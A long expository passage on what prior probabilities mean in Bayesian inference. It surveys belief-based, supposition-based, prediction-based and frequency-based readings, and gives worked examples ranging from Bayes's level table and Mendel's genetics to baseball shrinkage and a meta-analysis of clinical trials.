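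The arithmetic is valid. Any prior, combined with a distribution of the data for each parameter value, determines exactly one joint distribution of parameter and data. Bayes' theorem holds for this distribution because it satisfies the axioms of probability. For the two kinds of coin, the probability of "biased, and three heads" is 0.256 and the probability of "fair, and three heads" is 0.0625, so the total probability of three heads is 0.3185.

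The probability calculus does not settle what kind of probability the 0.3185 is. It can't be the chance of three heads with this coin, which is either 0.512 or 0.125. It could be a person's degree of belief, but only if they adopt the coin's chances as their own conditional degrees of belief. Suppose someone thinks the two kinds of coin are equally likely but distrusts long runs, so that even if they were sure the coin was biased, they would believe in three heads only to degree 0.2. Their beliefs imply that after three heads the coin is biased with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.125), or about 0.62. Putting the coin's chance into the theorem instead gives 0.80. Both calculations are correct, but the 0.80 is not this person's posterior belief, because they have not adopted the chance as their conditional degree of belief. The dispute is therefore over what entitles anyone to substitute the chance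 for their own degree of belief, or makes the substitution unnecessary.

### Everything is belief

De Finetti and Jaynes avoid the substitution by rejecting step 2. In their view, the sampling model is also a set of beliefs about what data to expect for each value of the parameter. Fowlie defends this with the example of a computer program that outputs either 1 or 0. It might be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi or reading a random source. Someone who has to predict the output without knowing which of these the program is doing is uncertain in either case, and their probability describes that uncertainty whatever its cause.

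Fowlie is mainly concerned with a dispute in particle physics, where no plausible process could have generated the parameter. Physicists call a theory unnatural if its unknown constants must have extremely precise values to agree with observation. In Fowlie's simplified example, two models predict the mass of the Z boson, which is about 100 GeV (a unit of particle mass). One model sets the squared mass equal to an unknown μ², and the other sets it equal to Λ² − μ², where Λ is 10¹⁸ GeV. The second model gives a mass this small only if μ² matches Λ² to about one part in 10³². If μ has the same prior in both models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the observed mass favours the first model by a factor of about 10³².

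Fowlie answers two critics of such reasoning. James Wells argues that it assumes a random process that selected μ, and that calling a value improbable is a fallacy if there is only one universe and its constants simply are what they are. Sabine Hossenfelder argues that a probability distribution over μ adds unnecessary structure to the theory. Fowlie replies to both that the prior describes a physicist's uncertainty about μ, so it assumes no random process and is not part of the theory. The reply works, but it means that the 10³² is only the factor by which someone with this prior should change their odds. Fowlie accepts that somebody might have started with odds of 10³² the other way.

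Hennig objects to the all-belief reading on the grounds that beliefs do not describe the process that generates the data, so data cannot refute them. Gelman and Shalizi report meeting Bayesian statisticians who had no interest in whether their models fitted the data, because they considered such models subjective by definition. Reading probability as belief does not require this attitude, though. Jaynes read it that way and also stressed how much we learn when a model fails to fit.

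On the all-belief reading, a failed check such as ten tails in a row shows that the person's beliefs were a bad guide, not that the person was lying about them. A scientist would usually want the failure to count against a hypothesis about the coin, for example that it is one of two kinds, but on this reading the sampling model contains no such hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi also raise a difficulty about the prior, which is that if statisticians believe their models to degree 0, the probabilities they publish in applied work are not their actual beliefs. Hennig concludes that a model of somebody's beliefs is an idealisation too, and asks why researchers who want to learn about the world should model a believer instead.

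### From chance to belief by supposition

People who want to keep real chances in the sampling model can try to convert them into degrees of belief before multiplying by the prior. For example, if H is the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time, a statistical model gives two heads in two tosses a probability of 0.16, and Bayesians then take 0.16 as their degree of belief in two heads given H. Sprenger's *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (2019) asks what justifies this conversion.

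Sprenger argues that the textbook definition of conditional probability does not help. It divides the probability of "H and two heads" by the probability of H, and the sampling model gives neither number. People also judge the 0.16 directly, without any division. The ratio is also undefined when H has probability zero, as every exact value of a parameter does under a continuous prior.

Sprenger thinks that Lewis's Principal Principle, which sets belief equal to known chance, does not apply here, although it seems to be what is needed. The principle is about chances in the actual world, whereas the claim that two rolls of an unbiased die have a 1/36 chance of giving two sixes is about a mathematical model. That claim follows from what "unbiased" means, so it would be true even if every die in the world were slightly biased.

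Sprenger's objection has less force if H is a claim about an actual coin. Lewis's principle concerns the degree of belief in an outcome *given* the proposition that its chance is x, and this proposition need not be true. A person who thinks that the coin might have a 0.8 chance of heads can therefore apply the principle as it stands. The objection has more force when nobody thinks that H could be exactly true, as is usual in applied statistics. Real tosses are never perfectly independent, and the chance of heads is never perfectly constant.

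Sprenger's alternative starts from Frank Ramsey's idea that your degree of belief in the data given H is how strongly you would expect the data if you supposed H to be true. For Sprenger, supposing H restricts attention to the possible worlds in which the coin behaves as H describes. In all of these worlds, the chance of two heads is 0.16, so by the Principal Principle a person in one of them should believe in two heads to degree 0.16. This is what it means to believe in two heads to degree 0.16 given H. Since the supposition can overrule what we know, the method also works for a die that we know to be biased.

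Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, replies that there are two ways of supposing something and that Sprenger runs them together. A standard pair of sentences shows the difference:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The first sentence uses hypothetical supposition. We add "Oswald didn't do it" to what we know, which includes the fact that somebody shot Kennedy, so the sentence is plainly true. The second uses subjunctive supposition. We imagine a different world, where there may have been no assassination, so the sentence is doubtful.

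Ordinary conditional probabilities, including those in Bayes' theorem, correspond to hypothetical supposition, in which we add an assumption to what we know. A supposition that overrules what we know is subjunctive. Dethier gives an example from climate science in which the two kinds of supposition lead to opposite results. Let H be the hypothesis that humans are not responsible for climate change, and let the evidence be patterns in the data that point to a large increase in the sun's output. If we add H to what we know, including that the planet has warmed, something else must have caused the warming, and we should expect such patterns. If we instead imagine a world in which humans had not changed the climate, there would have been no warming, and we should not expect them.

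These examples do not quite fit Sprenger's case, because the hypotheses in them assign no chance to the evidence. "Oswald didn't kill Kennedy" gives no probabilities for the findings of a commission of inquiry. But if H is the hypothesis that a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads on every toss, both kinds of supposition give a probability of 0.512 for three heads in three tosses, as long as the person has no other information about how the tosses came out.

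Dethier also has an argument that does not depend on the examples. If Sprenger keeps to hypothetical supposition, then adding an idealised model, which we know is false, to what we know produces a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If Sprenger keeps to subjunctive supposition, the method determines what we should believe in worlds that we know are not ours, and Dethier sees no reason why this should matter for which hypotheses the evidence supports in our world. So the conversion from chance to belief works for someone who thinks that one of the hypotheses might be true, but it faces these objections for the models that statisticians mostly use.

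### Beliefs held on the supposition of a model

Sprenger's broader proposal for these idealised models is to make every probability in the analysis, including the prior, relative to the model. The prior of one half is then how strongly the person would believe that the coin is biased if they were sure it was one of the two kinds, rather than how strongly they actually believe it. The posterior of 0.80 depends on the same supposition. This reading changes both Steps 1 and 2, since the prior and the sampling model are now beliefs that somebody would have if they accepted the model.

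Gelman and Shalizi similarly distinguish the statistician from the "Bayesian agent", a fictional creature that is certain that some value of the parameter is exactly true and can learn only by applying Bayes' theorem. The statistician is not certain of this and checks whether the agent's assumptions are causing problems. After ten tails in a row, the agent is almost sure that the coin is fair, but the statistician concludes that there must be another kind of coin.

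Hennig objects that statisticians who are prepared to drop the model can no longer use coherence to recommend their method, because a bookmaker who knows when they will drop it can make a Dutch book against them. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 0.8 chance of heads, and plans to drop this model if the first ten tosses are all tails. Under their present model, the probability of ten tails is about 0.0005, and the probability of heads on the eleventh toss after ten tails is 0.50. After dropping the model, they would believe in heads on that toss only to degree 0.10.

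The bookmaker sells this person two tickets at prices that the person considers fair:

- The first costs 50 pence and pays a pound if the eleventh toss is heads. The bookmaker refunds the price unless the first ten tosses are all tails.
- The second pays 40 pence if the first ten tosses are all tails. At a probability of 0.0005, its price is about a fiftieth of a penny.

If the ten tails come up, the person switches to the new model and is willing to sell the first ticket back for 10 pence. They lose 40 pence on that ticket and collect 40 pence on the second. If the ten tails do not come up, they get their 50 pence back and the second ticket is worthless. Either way, they lose the fiftieth of a penny they paid for the second ticket.

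This violates coherence, but the certain loss is very small. If the coin does land heads only one time in ten, a person who kept the old model would go on paying 50 pence for tickets worth 10. Hennig cites the Bayesian statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith for the same point, that a small certain loss can be better than the larger losses that a bad model causes. Hennig still seems to be right about the argument from coherence. The usual reason for requiring beliefs to follow Bayes' theorem is that anyone who departs from it can be made to lose money for certain, and these statisticians depart from it on purpose.

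One defence of the switch is that the person could have given the third kind of coin a small prior probability from the start, so switching merely imitates what Bayes' theorem would have done. Hennig replies that a different failure would have led to a different new model, and that nobody knows what a prior containing all these models would have implied. The switch may also go further than Bayes' theorem would. Suppose that the third kind lands tails with chance 0.9 and that its prior probability was one in a thousand. Ten tails would raise its probability only to about 0.42, so a person who abandons the old model completely is behaving as if they had given the third kind a much larger prior probability.

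A deeper problem arises if the person already knows that the model is false. A belief that depends on a supposition can be treated as a price for a bet that is called off if the supposition fails. If the supposition is certain to fail, every such bet is called off and no price can lose money, so coherence puts no constraint on these beliefs. Their value would have to come from some relation between the model and the world. For Gelman and Shalizi, the source of the data must resemble the model closely enough, in the respects that matter, for reasoning based on the model to be reliable. Dethier similarly suggests that what matters is how a particular model relates to its target.

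The statistician can answer the complaint about ambiguity by making the supposition explicit. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, consider both kinds of probability legitimate, but think that analyses are often not transparent about which kind they use. A statistician can say that the probability that the training course works is 0.92 if the model is right, and that the prior and the posterior are both beliefs on that supposition. The complaint still applies to reports that switch readings partway through, for instance by introducing the prior as a mathematical convenience and then presenting the 0.92 as the probability that the course works.

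### Probabilities as predictions

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proposes removing the distinction between epistemic and aleatory probability. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a choice of which features of the situation to consider and a function that turns those features into a number. This is easy to see for a weather forecast, and Höltgen thinks it is equally true of dice. When we give each face of an eight-sided die a probability of 1/8, we treat the die as symmetrical and ignore everything about the throw. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that took more into account and predicted roulette better than the usual probabilities do.

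On this account, a good set of predictions is calibrated. Höltgen calls predictions for any finite set of events calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen. In one of the paper's examples, carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of inconvenience, and being without one on a wet day causes 3. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 10 out of 100 days with a forecast probability of rain of 0.1, so leaving the umbrella at home causes 30 units in total and carrying it causes 90. On 100 days with a forecast of 0.6, leaving it at home causes 180 and carrying it causes 40. The two choices are equally good at a forecast of 0.25. This calculation is the same whether the forecasts came from a table of frequencies or from somebody's judgement.

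If Höltgen is right, the prior and the sampling model are numbers of the same kind, and the objection that Bayes' theorem mixes two kinds of probability fails. But their product may still not be useful, even when every number involved is a frequency. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population has a disease, and that a test gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people and detects 90 per cent of cases among hospital patients. Of 10,000 people in the population, 100 have the disease, so we would expect 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and Bayes' theorem gives a person with a positive test a 15 per cent probability of having the disease. But cases in the wider population are often milder, and the test might detect only 60 per cent of them. In that case we would expect only 60 correct alarms, and the true probability would be 11 per cent. The first calculation was wrong, although each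 frequency in it was accurate, because it applied a detection rate measured in hospital patients to the whole population.

This calculation violates a condition in Höltgen's derivation of conditional probability. If predictions for "A and B" and for B are calibrated on the same set of cases, then dividing the first by the second gives calibrated predictions for A among the cases where B happens. The prior and the sampling model therefore need to fit a common set of cases. We can identify that set for a disease and a test, but it is hard to name one for a physical constant, and nobody can count how many predictions were right because nobody ever sees the true value.

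The complaint about calibration is the only one that no choice of meaning can answer. The 0.80 for the coin of unknown origin and the sceptic's 0.31 are both valid results and clear as degrees of belief. But if these two people judged many such coins in this way, the proportion of biased coins among those that landed heads three times could not be both 80 per cent and 31 per cent. The statisticians Nancy Reid and David Cox ask for calibration from any posterior meant to inform other people, and neither coherence nor clarity ensures it.

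### Everything is chance

The remaining possibility is to reject step 1 by treating the prior as a chance too. This is correct for the bag of coins, because every number in that calculation was a frequency. No conversion is needed, and the result is calibrated if the description of the bag is accurate.

Hennig wants to extend this to cases without a bag by reading the prior as an idealised model of a process that generates parameter values. Statisticians already treat coin tosses as independent repetitions with a constant chance, although real tosses are not. Hennig asks them to take the same attitude to the prior, so that the prior and the sampling model both describe imagined processes of the same kind.

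In the fine-tuning dispute, Wells objected that there is one universe and that nobody drew its constants from anything. Fowlie could set this objection aside because a belief about μ does not require a draw. A physicist who reads the prior for μ as a model of chance has to imagine a process that could have given μ other values and explain why that process is a sensible choice.

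## When is a prior plainly a distribution of real parameter values?

The coins in the bag can be counted, so nobody has to imagine such a process for them. Statisticians who disagree about most other uses of Bayes' theorem accept it in cases like this one. The oldest such case is in the essay that gave the theorem its name, which Richard Price sent to the Royal Society in 1763, after Thomas Bayes's death.

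### A ball on a level table

Bayes, in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, describes a square table so level that a ball has the same chance of stopping in any two parts of equal size. Someone throws a ball W onto it and draws a line through where W stops, parallel to one side of the table. They then throw another ball, O, several times, and a throw is a success if O stops between that side and the line.

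Let θ be the distance from the side to the line, as a fraction of the table's width. θ is also the chance of a success on each throw of O, because O is equally likely to stop anywhere. The throw of W gives θ a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so the chance that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.5, for example, is 0.3.

Suppose that somebody who cannot see the table hears that 7 of 10 throws of O were successes. For a given θ, the chance of this result is 120 θ⁷(1−θ)³, where 120 is the number of orders in which 7 successes and 3 failures can occur. The prior density is 1 everywhere, so multiplying by it changes nothing. The integral of the expression from 0 to 1 is 1/11, and dividing by this gives the posterior density

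1320 θ⁷(1−θ)³.

Statisticians call this distribution Beta(8, 4). Its mean is 8/(8+4) = 2/3, slightly closer to 1/2 than the observed 7/10. The probability that the line is more than halfway across is about 0.89. Bayes worked with areas under the curve instead of this notation, but the answer is the same.

All of these numbers are frequencies. If someone repeated the experiment 11,000 times, with a new throw of W each time, each number of successes from 0 to 10 would come up about 1,000 times. Among the 1,000 or so repetitions with 7 successes, the line would be more than halfway across in about 887. The uniform prior is a claim about the table, which someone could check with a spirit level, and it is wrong if the table slopes, regardless of what anyone believes.

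The table also avoids the problem with the factory's cubes. A uniform distribution for θ is not uniform for θ², the chance of two successes in a row, but nobody has to choose which quantity is uniform, because the level surface makes the distance to the line uniform.

### Bayes's scholium

Bayes wanted a rule for any event that has happened some number of times and failed some number of times, whether or not a table is involved. In a scholium, or explanatory note, after the proof about the table, he proposes the same rule for "an event concerning the probability of which we absolutely know nothing".

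Bayes argues from indifference about the number of successes, not directly from indifference about θ. If we know nothing about an event, he says, we have no reason to expect it to happen any one number of times in n trials rather than another. On the table, too, each number of successes from 0 to n has probability 1/(n+1) before anyone throws W. We may therefore reason about the unknown event "as if its probability had been at first unfixed, and then determined" in a way that makes all these numbers equally probable.

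This step is mathematically valid. If, for every n, all possible numbers of successes in n trials are equally probable, then the probability of n successes in n trials is 1/(n+1). This probability is the average of θⁿ under the prior, and the uniform distribution is the only distribution between 0 and 1 with these averages. The argument also doesn't depend on whether we describe the chance by θ or by θ², because it starts from numbers of successes, which anyone can observe.

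The premise is weak because ignorance alone doesn't determine which set of possibilities to treat as equally probable. Someone who knows nothing about ten trials could just as well say that they have no reason to expect one order of successes and failures over another. There are 1,024 orders, and if each has probability 1/1,024, then five successes are 252 times as probable as none. Someone certain that θ = 1/2 would assign the same probabilities, and would learn nothing from the trials. After 7 successes in 10, they would still give success on the next trial a probability of 1/2, where Bayes would give it 2/3.

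The dispute over priors begins here, because Bayes extends the distribution produced by a thrown ball to cases where nothing is thrown. He seems to have seen the difficulty. According to Price's letter, Bayes first intended to assume the uniform prior as a postulate, but moved it out of the mathematics into the scholium because he thought some readers might not find it reasonable. In *Inverse Probability*, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher (1930) inferred that Bayes doubted the whole theory, since it was not published in his lifetime. Price's account supports only a doubt about the extension. Fisher also notes that Laplace soon took for granted, in general, what Bayes had tentatively proposed for a special case.

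### What the critics accept

Fisher accepts inference from a prior when the prior describes something real. If the population we are sampling was itself drawn at random from a "super-population" whose composition we know, Bayes' theorem gives the frequency distribution of the population's parameters, and Fisher calls this "a perfectly direct argument". In the same paper, he calls the method of inferring causes from a prior of ignorance "fundamentally false and devoid of foundation". He objects to assuming a constant prior when we know nothing about the super-population, because a constant is as arbitrary as any other choice.

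Fisher also explains the resulting probability as a frequency. Suppose that four pairs of measurements have a correlation of 0.99, and that the posterior probability of a population correlation below 0.765 is 10 per cent. If we repeatedly chose a population at random, took four pairs from it, and kept only the samples with a correlation of 0.99, then 10 per cent of those samples would come from populations with a correlation below 0.765.

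The philosopher Henry Kyburg (1993), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, quotes a later remark of Fisher's to the same effect: "When there really is exact knowledge a priori Bayes' method is available." Kyburg states the condition as knowledge of a joint distribution of hypotheses and data, and gives an example that all sides accept. One urn holds a white ball and a black ball, and another holds one white and two black. Someone chooses an urn with equal chances, draws a ball at random, and finds that it is black. The probability that it came from the first urn is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/3) = 3/7. A frequentist interprets 3/7 as a long-run proportion and a subjectivist interprets it as a coherent opinion, but both calculate it the same way. They can still disagree about whether it applies to one particular draw, but the same dispute arises for a single toss of a fair coin, so it isn't about priors.

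Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, drew the boundary in much the same place. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, gives an example from genetics. A hybrid plant with one dominant and one recessive copy of a gene (Aa) fertilises itself and has an offspring that shows the dominant trait. The offspring could be AA or Aa, which look alike, and Mendel's laws give these the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. To find out which it is, the experimenter lets the offspring fertilise itself in turn. An AA plant never produces recessive descendants, while an Aa plant produces one with chance 1/4 each time. If ten descendants all show the dominant trait, the probability of AA is

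(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.90.

A single theory supplies both the prior and the sampling model, so neither needs an outside assumption. Neyman considers such examples rare. In one more typical problem, a clinic wants to estimate a patient's blood pressure. It is easy to think of the true value as random, because the clinic has a steady stream of patients from the same part of society, but the statistician hasn't been told how blood pressure is distributed among them. In another, researchers are screening a chemical compound for an effect on cancer, and Neyman thinks that treating the true effect as random at all does "some violence against common sense".

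If everyone accepts the literal cases, they may not be Bayesian in any interesting sense. Reid mentions a 2020 survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Ohio, whose analysis used information about the tests' accuracy from the manufacturers' validation studies. Reid says that when there is considerable evidence of this kind for the distribution of the parameters, the results follow directly from the probability calculus, and it is debatable whether to call the analysis Bayesian. The Ohio case seems less literal than the table, though, because a validation study estimates the error rates of one test. The spread in the resulting distribution reflects the study's limited size, not a variety of tests with different error rates.

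### Estimating the prior from parallel cases

Fisher's condition of exact knowledge is hard to meet. Kyburg would relax it by letting the prior vary within known limits. If we know only that each urn has at least a 0.2 chance of being chosen, the probability that the first urn was chosen, given that a black ball was drawn, is between 0.16 and 0.75. This range is justified but not very informative. In Neyman's clinic, the other patients provide better information.

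Herbert Robbins turned this idea into a general method, empirical Bayes, in the 1950s. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers. Each driver has their own long-run average number of claims per year, θ, and their claims in any one year follow a Poisson distribution with mean θ, so the chance of x claims is e^(−θ)θˣ/x!. This year 8,000 drivers make no claim and 1,400 make one. The insurer wants to know how many claims to expect next year from the 8,000 who made none.

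Under the Poisson formula, the chance of one claim is θ times the chance of no claim, for any θ. Averaged over all the drivers, the proportion with one claim therefore equals the proportion with no claim multiplied by the average θ of the drivers with no claim. That average is about 1,400/8,000 = 0.175, which is the posterior mean of θ for a claim-free driver. The prior is the distribution of θ among the 10,000 drivers. The insurer obtained the posterior mean without knowing this distribution, because the other drivers' claims supplied the information about it that the calculation needs.

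Other problems require an assumption about the shape of the prior. In the most common version, the calculation has four steps.

1. There are k parameters, θ₁ to θₖ, such as the abilities of k players. Each has an estimate xᵢ, which differs from θᵢ by a random error with variance 1.
2. Assume that the θs follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and unknown variance τ².
3. The estimates then have mean μ and variance 1 + τ², since the errors add to the spread. Both can be estimated from the data: μ by the average of the xs, and 1/(1 + τ²) by (k−3)/V, where V is the sum of the squared distances of the xs from their average.
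4. Apply Bayes' theorem with these values. The posterior mean of θᵢ is μ + (xᵢ − μ) × τ²/(1 + τ²), so each estimate moves towards the average of the group.

The movement in the last step, which statisticians call shrinkage, is large when the θs vary little compared with the errors. If τ² is 1/4, only a fifth of each estimate's distance from the average remains. An extreme estimate in such a group is probably extreme mostly by chance.

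A model like this, whose parameters have a distribution that itself has unknown parameters, is called a hierarchical model. Another example is the model of American voting in which the gap between rich and poor varied from state to state. Empirical Bayes treats the estimates of μ and τ as exact, so it somewhat understates the uncertainty when the group is small. A fully Bayesian analysis gives μ and τ a prior of their own, but this brings back the original problem at a higher level, because the k players provide k values of θ but there is only one μ and one τ.

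### Eighteen batters

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied the method to 18 major-league baseball players who each had 45 at-bats at the start of the 1970 season. They used only the hits in those at-bats to predict each player's batting average (hits divided by at-bats) for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente because they wanted one unusually good hitter in the sample, and added all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

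After rescaling the averages so that each had an error variance of about 1, Efron and Morris found that V was about 19. The estimate of 1/(1 + τ²) was therefore 15/19, or 0.79, so each player's prediction kept only 21 per cent of his distance from the group's average of .265. Clemente's early average of .400 became a prediction of .290, and the weakest early average, .156, became .239.

On the rescaled measure, the predictions had a total squared error of 5.01, compared with 17.56 for the early averages. The shrunken prediction was closer than the early average for 15 of the 18 players. In this example the parameters can also be observed almost directly, because most players batted several hundred more times. The early averages ran from .156 to .400 and the later ones only from .200 to .346. The fitted prior corresponds to a standard deviation in ability of about .034. The later averages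 had a standard deviation of about .038, part of which was still luck.

This is one small example, which Efron and Morris designed to illustrate the method, although they say it was the first they tried. Its success doesn't show that any process drew the players' abilities from a normal distribution. Charles Stein and Willard James had already proved that shrinkage of this kind reduces the expected total squared error for any fixed values of the θs, as long as there are enough of them. With 18 players, the expected total is 18 without shrinkage. With shrinkage, it is 3 if all the players are equally able, and it rises towards 18 as their abilities spread out. A statistician who refuses to give abilities a distribution can therefore still use the estimator if they suspect that the players are fairly similar.

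The guarantee covers only the total error. Efron and Morris calculate that the expected squared error for a single unusual player can be as much as 4.6 times what it would be without shrinkage. Clemente was such a player. His prediction of .290 was well below the .346 he went on to hit, and people who followed baseball already knew from earlier seasons that he was exceptional. To them, he was not exchangeable with the other 17, just as the student who attended no lectures was not exchangeable with the rest of the class. Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far any estimate could move. With a loose limit, Clemente's prediction rose to .334 and the total error fell a little further. A tighter limit gave him .351, but the total error was then larger than with full shrinkage.

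### Twenty-three thousand trials

The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews collects the results of clinical trials across medicine. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021) used the main result of each of 23,551 randomised trials from it to study the size of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by the standard error of its estimate. This ratio can't be observed, but the z-value, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, equals the ratio plus a random error with variance 1.

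They fitted the z-values with a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero, then subtracted 1 from each variance to remove the error. One component, for instance, covers 31 per cent of the trials, and its standard deviation falls from 1.74 for the z-values to 1.42 for the signal-to-noise ratios. This is the same operation as estimating τ² for the batters, but with a more flexible distribution.

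The ratios were small. A trial's power is its probability of reaching statistical significance given the true effect, and investigators usually plan for 80 or 90 per cent. The median power was 13 per cent, and about 88 per cent of the trials had power below 80 per cent. Significant results therefore tend to exaggerate the true effect, because a trial with low power usually reaches significance only when chance inflates its estimate. A result that is only just significant typically overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7.

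We can then use the distribution as a prior for a single trial. The ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial compared two ways of guiding treatment for septic shock. It estimated that one of them reduced the death rate by 25 per cent (a log hazard ratio of −0.29), with a 95 per cent interval that just included no effect. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn shrink this estimate to −0.18, a reduction of about 16 per cent, and calculate a 91 per cent probability that the effect is favourable.

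Unlike the players' later averages, these true effects are never observed. Their distribution depends on the assumption that each trial's estimate is unbiased with a normal error. The database also probably contains too many favourable results, because some disappointing trials go unpublished. If so, the true power is even lower. *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* provides some support by a different method, using the database's grouping of trials of the same treatment, and again finds considerable overoptimism among significant results.

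A signal-to-noise ratio depends on the size of the trial as well as on the treatment, so the 23,551 values reflect how people do medical research as much as they reflect medicine. They are still real values. Neyman's objection about cancer compounds is much weaker here, because nobody has to suppose that nature draws a treatment's effect at random. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn suggest that non-Bayesians can regard the distribution as an empirical model of the true effects across trials. A list of fixed numbers has a distribution in this sense, just as the heights of the people in a room do.

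### Joining one case to the others

A list of fixed numbers becomes a prior for one particular case only if there is a reason to treat that case as a member of the list. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) say that their results hold for a trial picked at random from the database, and also for a trial that is exchangeable with those in the database, which means in practice that we have no prior reason to expect its statistical properties to differ from theirs. Whether a trial meets the second condition is a judgement, and the database is not a random sample of all trials.

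The judgement can make a large difference. Across the whole database, 95 per cent intervals contain the true effect about 95 per cent of the time, but the figure is only 89 per cent among trials with significant results and 97 per cent among the others. A reader who knows that a trial was significant should use the 89 per cent figure. By the same reasoning, a reader who also knows the disease, the drug and the size of the trial should use the figure for trials that share those features, if there are data on enough of them to calculate it. The 2021 analysis of ANDROMEDA-SHOCK uses none of this information. Van Zwet (2022) acknowledges in slides that treating a trial as exchangeable with the rest means "ignoring all distinguishing features".

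One way to ignore less is to add a level to the hierarchy. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman, 2024) uses 1,635 groups of trials to estimate how much average effects differ between groups and how much effects vary within a group. A single new trial then counts as one of several that researchers might have run on the same question, and that question as one of many in the database.

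All these priors describe values of θ that exist, or that a device can produce on demand, but the link to the case at hand gets looser from one example to the next. A throw of W set the position of Bayes's line, and anyone can throw it again. Mendel's laws apply to any offspring of a hybrid plant. Grouping Clemente with the other 17 players requires disregarding his record, and grouping a trial with 23,550 others requires disregarding what it tested. The data alone can't settle which features to disregard when choosing a population. Where there are no other cases to join, as with a physical constant, one option, suggested by Gelman and Hennig, is to treat the problem itself as a draw from a distribution of possible situations.

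## What does it mean to read any prior as an idealised parameter-generating process?

Treating a problem as a draw from a distribution of possible situations means imagining a process that nobody has observed. Hennig's case for doing this starts from how statisticians already treat data. They reason as if repeatable random processes produced the data, usually without being able to show that such processes exist. Hennig calls a deliberate version of this habit frequentism-as-model, and the proposal about priors extends it to parameters.

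### Treating data as if a process produced them

Traditional frequentists identify a coin's chance of heads with the frequency of heads in an endless run of tosses. Hennig points out that a model of independent tosses also assigns probabilities to whole series of tosses, so a frequentist who takes the model literally has to imagine repeating the entire series, which may itself be infinite.

Someone who adopts frequentism-as-model temporarily thinks about the tosses as if such a process produced them, without claiming that it did. The view is compatible with determinism. For example, the 10,000th binary digit of pi is fixed, but a person can still think of it as the digit at a randomly chosen position. Hennig considers it a category error to ask whether a probability model is true of reality. Models are tools for thinking and communicating, and whoever proposes one has to show that it suits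 the purpose of the analysis, fits the data in the respects that matter, and agrees with existing knowledge of the subject.

The data alone rarely determine which model to use. Gelman and Hennig cite the statistician Laurie Davies, who analysed measurements of copper in drinking water. Three distributions with different shapes fitted the measurements well but gave very different confidence intervals for the centre of the distribution. A researcher who believed one of the three was the true model would have no reason to look at the other two.

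Treating observations as repetitions means deciding to ignore the differences between them, and other people can dispute that decision. Hennig's example is a 2005 meta-analysis by Shang and colleagues, which pooled eight trials of homeopathy against placebo. It allowed each trial its own effect and modelled the eight effects as independent draws from one distribution. It found no evidence that homeopathy did better than placebo, and *The Lancet* ran an editorial announcing the end of homeopathy. But only two of the eight trials used the individual prescribing that many homeopaths consider the only proper kind. Drawing all eight effects from one distribution treats this difference as irrelevant, which is reasonable for someone who already thinks homeopathy is a placebo but will not persuade anyone who does not. Under this model, the evidence about the distribution also comes from eight trials,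 not several thousand patients. Hennig concludes that the same analysis could support a call for more good trials. This criticism applies to the statistical argument and is not evidence that homeopathy works.

The distribution of trial effects in this example is already a model of how parameters arise. Nobody thinks the effects were literally drawn at random, and Hennig calls the distribution a convenient modelling device.

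Frequentists also apply their models to things that happen only once. A model of monthly unemployment gives last March's figure a distribution, although that month cannot be repeated. Gelman and Hennig note that the sample size for such data would be one if analysts did not construct repetition, for instance by treating each month's random shock as a fresh draw from the same distribution. Hennig accepts models of unrepeatable situations in general. A person can think of such a situation as repeatable, and of its outcomes as having tendencies that would show if it were repeated. But such a model is harder to defend to others, and data cannot be used to check the probability it gives to a single case.

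### How Hennig came to the proposal

The proposal grew out of a complaint Hennig made in March 2012 in *U-PHIL*, a blog comment on a paper by Gelman. Hennig demanded, "Explain what the modeled probabilities mean!" Gelman seemed to read sampling models as frequentists do, but the paper gave the prior no frequentist meaning, and Hennig objected to mixing the two kinds of probability.

Hennig knew of one answer, from a talk in which Gelman had described priors informally. In Hennig's paraphrase, they were distributions "over all kinds of problems a data analyst may encounter" that look like the current one. Hennig called this a nice idea but saw no satisfactory way to decide which problems count as repetitions of which. Hennig also did not think there was yet an empirical basis for working out a prior this way, though it might make a research programme. The distribution that van Zwet, Schwab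 and Senn later estimated from 23,551 clinical trials is a step in that direction.

Gelman and Hennig then wrote a paper together, which circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2017. They gave the name "falsificationist Bayes" to analyses like Gelman's study of American voting, in which researchers read the sampling model as an idealised description of how the data arise and change it if it fails a test.

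The paper leaves the meaning of the prior open and describes three options. In the first, the prior is an idealised process that generates parameter values, though it may only ever produce one. Gelman and Hennig call this "a rather bold idealization" but add that "frequentists are no strangers to such idealizations either". In the second, the prior is a technical device for getting good estimates. In the third, it expresses degrees of belief, assuming that the sampling model holds.

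The comparison with other frequentist idealisations is partly fair, since last March's unemployment figure is as unrepeatable as the parameter of a single study. But a series of 200 months contains 200 shocks, and an analyst can check whether they look like draws from one distribution. With a single parameter, there is no such series to check the prior against.

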